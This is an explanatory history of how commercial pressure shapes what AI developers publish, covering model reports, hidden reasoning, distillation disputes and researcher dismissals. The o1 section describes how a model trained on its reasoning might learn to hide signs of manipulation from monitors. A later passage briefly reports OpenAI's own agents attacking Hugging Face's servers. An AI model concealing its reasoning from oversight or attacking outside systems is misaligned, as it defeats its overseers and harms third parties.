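A company that sells text has reasons to reveal little about how it makes that text, because a published method helps competitors and a published fault can put off customers. Critics often treat three claims about the effect on research as one: developers publish less than they did, less of what they know is safe to publish, and their researchers are less free. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a laboratory might withhold a harmless paper because a rival would copy it, yet leave its staff free to criticise its products.

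### From GPT-3's paper to GPT-4's report

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gave competitors much of what they needed to attempt a copy. It lists eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens, and gives each one's layer count and training settings. About 60% of the training mix came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from other web pages, books and Wikipedia. The researchers admitted that a bug had left some test material in the training data, and that retraining would have cost too much. They were vaguer about the books, 16% of the mix, which they described only as two "internet-based" collections.

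OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, the hardware and amount of computing used to train it, the make-up of its training data and the training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, but did not say which reason applied to which omission.

OpenAI left these numbers out of even its scientific results. It had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by fitting the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. Here C is the computing used in training, and a, b and c are constants. The prediction was very accurate, which is useful for anyone planning a large model. But the report graphs each model's computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's and does not state the constants.

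Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge at GPT-4's launch that safety was not yet as salient a reason for the secrecy as competition, though he expected that to change. His statement is good evidence that competition mattered more, because safety would have been the more flattering explanation. It also fits what OpenAI withheld, such as the model's size, which would help a rival decide how many chips to buy but would be useless to a spammer. The training method is a harder case, because it could help a careless developer build something dangerous, though only a developer that could afford the computing.

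Before ChatGPT, a developer could publish a paper and keep the model to itself, as DeepMind did with Gopher. With GPT-4, anyone with $20 could use the model, but OpenAI did not publish how it had made it. One would expect this change once the text became worth selling, because a company earns money from access and usually nothing from a paper.

Outsiders can learn less than before about how developers build models, but developers now publish more about how their models behave. Anthropic's long system card for Mythos Preview, for example, was mostly about abilities, tests and risks.

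### Reasoning that customers cannot read

In September 2024, OpenAI applied the same policy to part of the text that its o1 model generated. Users could not read the reasoning behind an answer, only a summary that the model had written. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists three considerations behind the decision: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the reasoning.

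OpenAI had a serious reason for wanting to leave its model's reasoning untrained. Monitoring the reasoning might reveal that the model was trying to manipulate someone, but a model trained to make its reasoning look acceptable might learn to leave such signs out. However, untrained reasoning can contain things that OpenAI would not want a customer to read.

The risk of showing offensive text justifies hiding the reasoning from most ChatGPT users, but it does not explain why OpenAI also withheld it from researchers who were willing to read such text. Competition explains this better. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison interpreted "competitive advantage" as a wish to stop others from training on reasoning that OpenAI had paid to develop. He was unhappy with the decision because programmers who build on a model need to see how it arrived at an answer.

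For a while, competition also pushed companies toward more openness. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with its reasoning visible and a paper on the method, and within weeks OpenAI was showing users fuller summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic and Google both let users read raw reasoning that spring, but by the end of May they had switched to summaries too.

### Papers that Google held back

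Google had learned that publishing research can help its competitors. In 2017 its researchers described the transformer, the network design that the "T" in GPT stands for, and OpenAI built its products on it. In February 2023, Jeff Dean told Google's researchers that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products, according to The Washington Post.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

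A six-month embargo on publication makes commercial sense. Language model prices have fallen so fast that the delay protects most of a new technique's value and still lets the paper appear.

The Financial Times also reported that the rules made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products. Fear of copying cannot justify this restriction, because a description of Gemini's faults gives rivals little to copy. Such papers are useful mainly to customers and safety researchers.

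Secrecy may have made it harder for DeepMind to hire and keep staff. According to Zeki Data, a firm that tracks where engineers work, DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East was 49% in 2022–23 but only 18.6% three years later. In early 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Zeki suggested that the publication rules had weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions.

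Current and former staff gave Nolan other explanations, including rivals' cash offers, low morale and shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Anthropic publishes little about how it trains Claude, yet it hired 22 people for each one who left in 2025. Researchers evidently accept secrecy when the rest of the offer is good enough, so recruitment puts little pressure on a company to publish.

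### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index tries to measure disclosure across the industry. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that others can adapt, including all the language models in this history. The index gives a company one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it meets, which cover how the company builds its model, how the model works and how people use it. In the first edition, in October 2023, the highest scores were only 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

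| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The 2025 average comes from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the website of Stanford CRFM, the university centre that runs the project. Stanford University's news report (2025) gives 40 instead. The average fell by 17 or 18 points in a year and a half, depending on the source, and critics can easily quote that as proof of growing secrecy.

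The fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because both the indicators and the mix of companies changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) changed the indicators for the first time and made several of them harder to satisfy. All 14 developers in the 2024 edition had agreed to prepare reports on themselves, which probably kept out some of the most secretive. For 2025, only seven companies sent in reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, including those for Anthropic, Mistral and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

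The rise in 2024 has a similar problem, because the researchers relied on public information in 2023 but let companies disclose new facts in their reports in 2024. All eight developers that appeared in both editions improved, by 19 points on average, but AI21 gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one.

The differences between companies are more informative than the averages. IBM scored 95 for transparency in 2025, the highest score in any edition, though it is as commercial as any company on the list. It sells mainly to large businesses, whose lawyers may want to know what a model was trained on before they use it. Stanford University concluded that transparency depends mostly on how far each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. Commercial pressure can therefore produce openness when buyers ask for it, but people who want help with an email rarely ask about training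 data.

Developers of the leading models now publish less about how they make them. The best evidence for this comes from comparing individual reports, such as GPT-3's and GPT-4's. The index shows that many companies disclose little, but it cannot yet show a clear trend.

### Text that trains a competitor

A developer that publishes nothing about its methods still reveals something with every answer it sells. In distillation, a developer sends a list of questions to a strong model, the teacher, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce them. The training works like pre-training, with the teacher's answers in place of web pages. For a question x and an answer of T tokens, it lowers the student's loss:

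L = −(1/T) Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here q is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's token yₜ, given the question and the answer so far. If that probability is 10%, the token adds 2.3 to the sum. If training raises it to 50%, the token adds only 0.7.

Someone with the teacher model's weights could train a new model to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible token. A customer normally gets only the tokens the teacher chose, which carry less information. But a good answer to a hard question is still excellent training material, and a developer cannot sell the answer without giving it to the customer. Ordinary software does not have this weakness, since a customer can use a spreadsheet for years without learning how to build one.

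AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and government records on the use of US models to train Chinese ones. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen further. At the time, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1. Even if each answer used 10,000 tokens, including the hidden reasoning, all 5,000 would have cost about $3,000.

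A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because a Chinese team could pay for an expensive answer once and use it in training as often as it liked. The student model also costs less to run, which matters to developers who are short of chips.

Larger efforts still cost little compared with a leading model. Anthropic has alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fox News. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer could easily reach. At 1,000 tokens per answer and the Opus 4.6 price of $25 per million tokens, the output would have cost about $400,000.

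OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing models, but a breach can look just like normal use. This gives them a reason to hide their models' reasoning, screen requests and check who their customers are. These defences may also hinder outside researchers, who often study a model by sending it thousands of systematic questions.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

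American companies made the accusation first, and the government took it up. In testimony to a House committee on China, Mahmood cited an OpenAI memo of February 2026 that accused DeepSeek and others of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar charge. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios also argued that models built this way have fragile foundations and may not stay reliable.

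On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies alleged that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, and that they had sent millions of requests since late 2024, spread over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection. DeepSeek allegedly copied skills including creative and occupational writing. The agencies also described developers sharing premium subscriptions to save money, which exploits a flat fee in the way most harmful to the seller.

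Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot unveiled K3, so any use of it probably came late in K3's training. If the allegation is correct, the screen Anthropic built into Fable 5 to stop distillation did not fully work.

The Chinese government rejected the charges. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique that American companies also use, and said some of them had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry accused the United States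 of double standards and of trying to protect a monopoly.

The ministry is right that the technique is common and, in itself, legal. The American companies are also awkward victims, because writers and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission. But the ministry did not answer the advisory's objection, which was to the use of disguised accounts and breaches of contract to get the text.

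Nobody outside the companies can tell how much distillation has contributed. A US official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, crediting engineering, algorithms, data and model design as well. A list of requests cannot settle this because it shows what a company collected, not how much its model improved. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks above GPT-6 Astra on one general index, which suggests that Moonshot did more than copy OpenAI, though it could have trained on the outputs of several companies' models.

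The case shows that selling text is commercially risky for a company, but not that it endangers anyone else. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher model's safeguards, so governments could use the copied abilities for cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance. Mistral's finding that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused only about half of harmful cyber requests fits that argument, but Mistral is a competitor, and the finding does not show that distillation was the cause. DeepSeek could have trained its model to refuse more often, whatever data it had learned from.

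### Safety research that improves the product

Work meant to make models safer can also make them easier to sell, in which case publishing it helps competitors. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published an early version in 2017, and in 2022 OpenAI published a paper on how it used the method to train InstructGPT.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), led OpenAI's work on alignment until 2021. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, he defended that work in an essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano had wanted a simple way to train models towards goals that people can recognise but cannot write as a formula. More ambitious safety methods, in which AI systems help people judge work they could not check alone, would need to build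 on something like it.

Christiano thought that the RLHF research had sped up AI only slightly. Developers can get a fairly good assistant without RLHF by training a model to imitate good answers, and companies would have had more and more reason to invent the method themselves as models improved. He also argued that withholding it would have caused trouble later. Models would have kept gaining unused abilities, and the public would have underestimated them until companies found a way to bring those abilities out, perhaps quite suddenly.

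Critics replied that this left out what happened to the market. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, emphasised the investment and attention that ChatGPT had attracted. On this view, RLHF turned an erratic text generator into something that millions of people wanted, and the resulting investment sped up everything else. Christiano answered that a chatbot trained only on good example conversations would have had much the same effect.

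OpenAI's own results support part of each case. In the 2022 paper, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. This made RLHF a cheap way for a company to improve its product. But the *GPT-4 Technical Report* attributes the model's exam results mainly to pre-training, and GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice questions before and after RLHF. The method seems to have made the models much more useful without adding much knowledge or skill.

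Christiano is therefore persuasive about ability but less so about sales. The race of early 2023 began because a chatbot had become popular, and did not require a scientific advance. For the same reason, OpenAI asked forecasters about dates, publicity and sales when it asked how the launch of GPT-4 might accelerate the race. It is unclear whether a version without RLHF would have been popular enough to start the race. Google had trained LaMDA on people's ratings and examples without using RLHF, and it talked well enough that some of its makers wanted to release it. That supports Christiano's view, but the public never compared such a chatbot with ChatGPT.

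The dispute affects whether less is now safe to publish. Someone who fears careless products should want every company to know how to train a model to refuse harmful requests, while someone who fears the race itself may want safety researchers to keep quiet about methods that also raise sales. Publishing the details of a working cyberattack is dangerous on either view, and stronger models have made such details easier to find. Developers have offered little evidence that disclosing most of what they now withhold, such as a model's size or the make-up of its data, would harm anyone but themselves.

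### Researchers and their employers

The longest-running dispute about researchers' freedom began at Google in late 2020, a few months after GPT-3 went on sale. Timnit Gebru, who led an AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, had written a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that large language models use a lot of energy and absorb prejudice from collections of text too big for anyone to check. It also warned that readers mistake fluent text for a sign of understanding when the model has only put together likely words.

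Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She asked who had reviewed it and on what grounds, and wrote that if Google did not tell her, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean told staff that the paper had reached the company's reviewers only a day before the deadline, and that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice. An academic conference accepted the paper after its own review and published it in March 2021, which weakens the claim that it fell below scientific standards. The month Gebru left, Reuters reported that Google had begun an extra review of papers on sensitive topics and had told some researchers to strike a positive tone, which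 suggests the problem was wider than one paper.

In February 2021, Google fired Mitchell, who had been searching her work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential files out of the company.

In 2023, OpenAI researchers estimated that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks done by about 80% of American workers. In December 2025, Wired reported that the company had become more reluctant to publish findings on AI's possible economic harms, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for that reason. One was Tom Cunningham, a co-author of the study of how people use ChatGPT. He wrote in a parting message that the team was turning into an advocacy arm for the company.

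OpenAI said it had hired its first chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research. An executive had also told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects. That aim is reasonable for a company, but it gives researchers a reason to hold back a finding until they have good news to go with it. The report relies mostly on unnamed sources, and no one has identified a finished paper that OpenAI blocked.

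In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. ChatGPT had made the company so valuable that some people's shares were worth millions of dollars. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company released former staff from the agreements.

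In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what information the three had shared or with whom.

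The researchers published their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate an attack by its own agents on Hugging Face's servers. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. The researchers warned that how the company had talked about the dismissals was discouraging other staff from disagreeing openly.

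Both accounts could be accurate but incomplete. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, especially if the rule is broad. As a company's methods become more valuable, it has reason to treat more of what its staff know as sensitive, including some information that outside evaluators need. Only the messages would show whether the three were careless or OpenAI applied its rules too strictly, and neither side has published them.

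These cases show that employers have sometimes restricted critical research and speech, and that they decide in private what counts as confidential. How often this happens is unknown, because nobody counts the papers that researchers never submit. The people who complain most freely have usually left the company, as David Robinson had when he criticised OpenAI's launches in The Atlantic. That could mean current staff are afraid to speak, or that those who stay mostly agree with their employer.

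### Attempts at common rules

Several groups tried to agree on rules before so much money was involved. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that major technology companies founded in 2016, published recommendations on responsible publication in 2021. It asked researchers to discuss possible harms in their papers, managers to consider those harms early in a project, and conferences to include them in peer review. In October 2023 it also advised developers of the most capable models to restrict access at first and widen it in stages.

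The guidance was voluntary. Meta, one of the Partnership's founders, published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B nine months later. Companies that restricted access, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, already had commercial reasons to do so, and it is hard to find a launch that the guidance changed.

In May 2022, four Stanford scholars, including Liang and Bommasani, proposed a review board in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*. They objected to each developer setting its release policy alone, because one careless release could harm everybody and companies had strong economic incentives to move quickly. They took no position on how open developers should be, but wanted the field to work out its norms through a series of actual cases.

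Under their plan, a developer would announce which models were available for study. A researcher would then submit a short proposal stating the project's aims, the access it needed and how it would handle the risks. At least three reviewers, including the developer, would judge the proposal, and the board would recommend whether to approve it. The developer would make the final decision, but everyone could see when it had gone against the board's advice. OpenAI had chosen GPT-2's research partners without any such check.

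No such board appears to have started work. Under the plan, companies would have received free advice and help from researchers, but they would have had to let outsiders, and possibly competitors, into their decisions. Liang and colleagues also limited the plan to research access, which left out product launches to ordinary users. Six months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and from then on the most important releases were products. Any researcher could buy access to these products for a few cents, but the weights, data and training details that a board might have helped researchers get became more valuable for companies to withhold.

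Bommasani and Liang later helped create the transparency index. The index can score companies without their consent, which may be why it has lasted. It can embarrass a developer after a launch, whereas the board would have given outsiders a say beforehand.

Governments have since made some disclosure compulsory. The EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. A California law has required the largest developers to publish their safety policies since January 2026. It also protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a responsible manager, but it does not mention outside evaluators such as METR.
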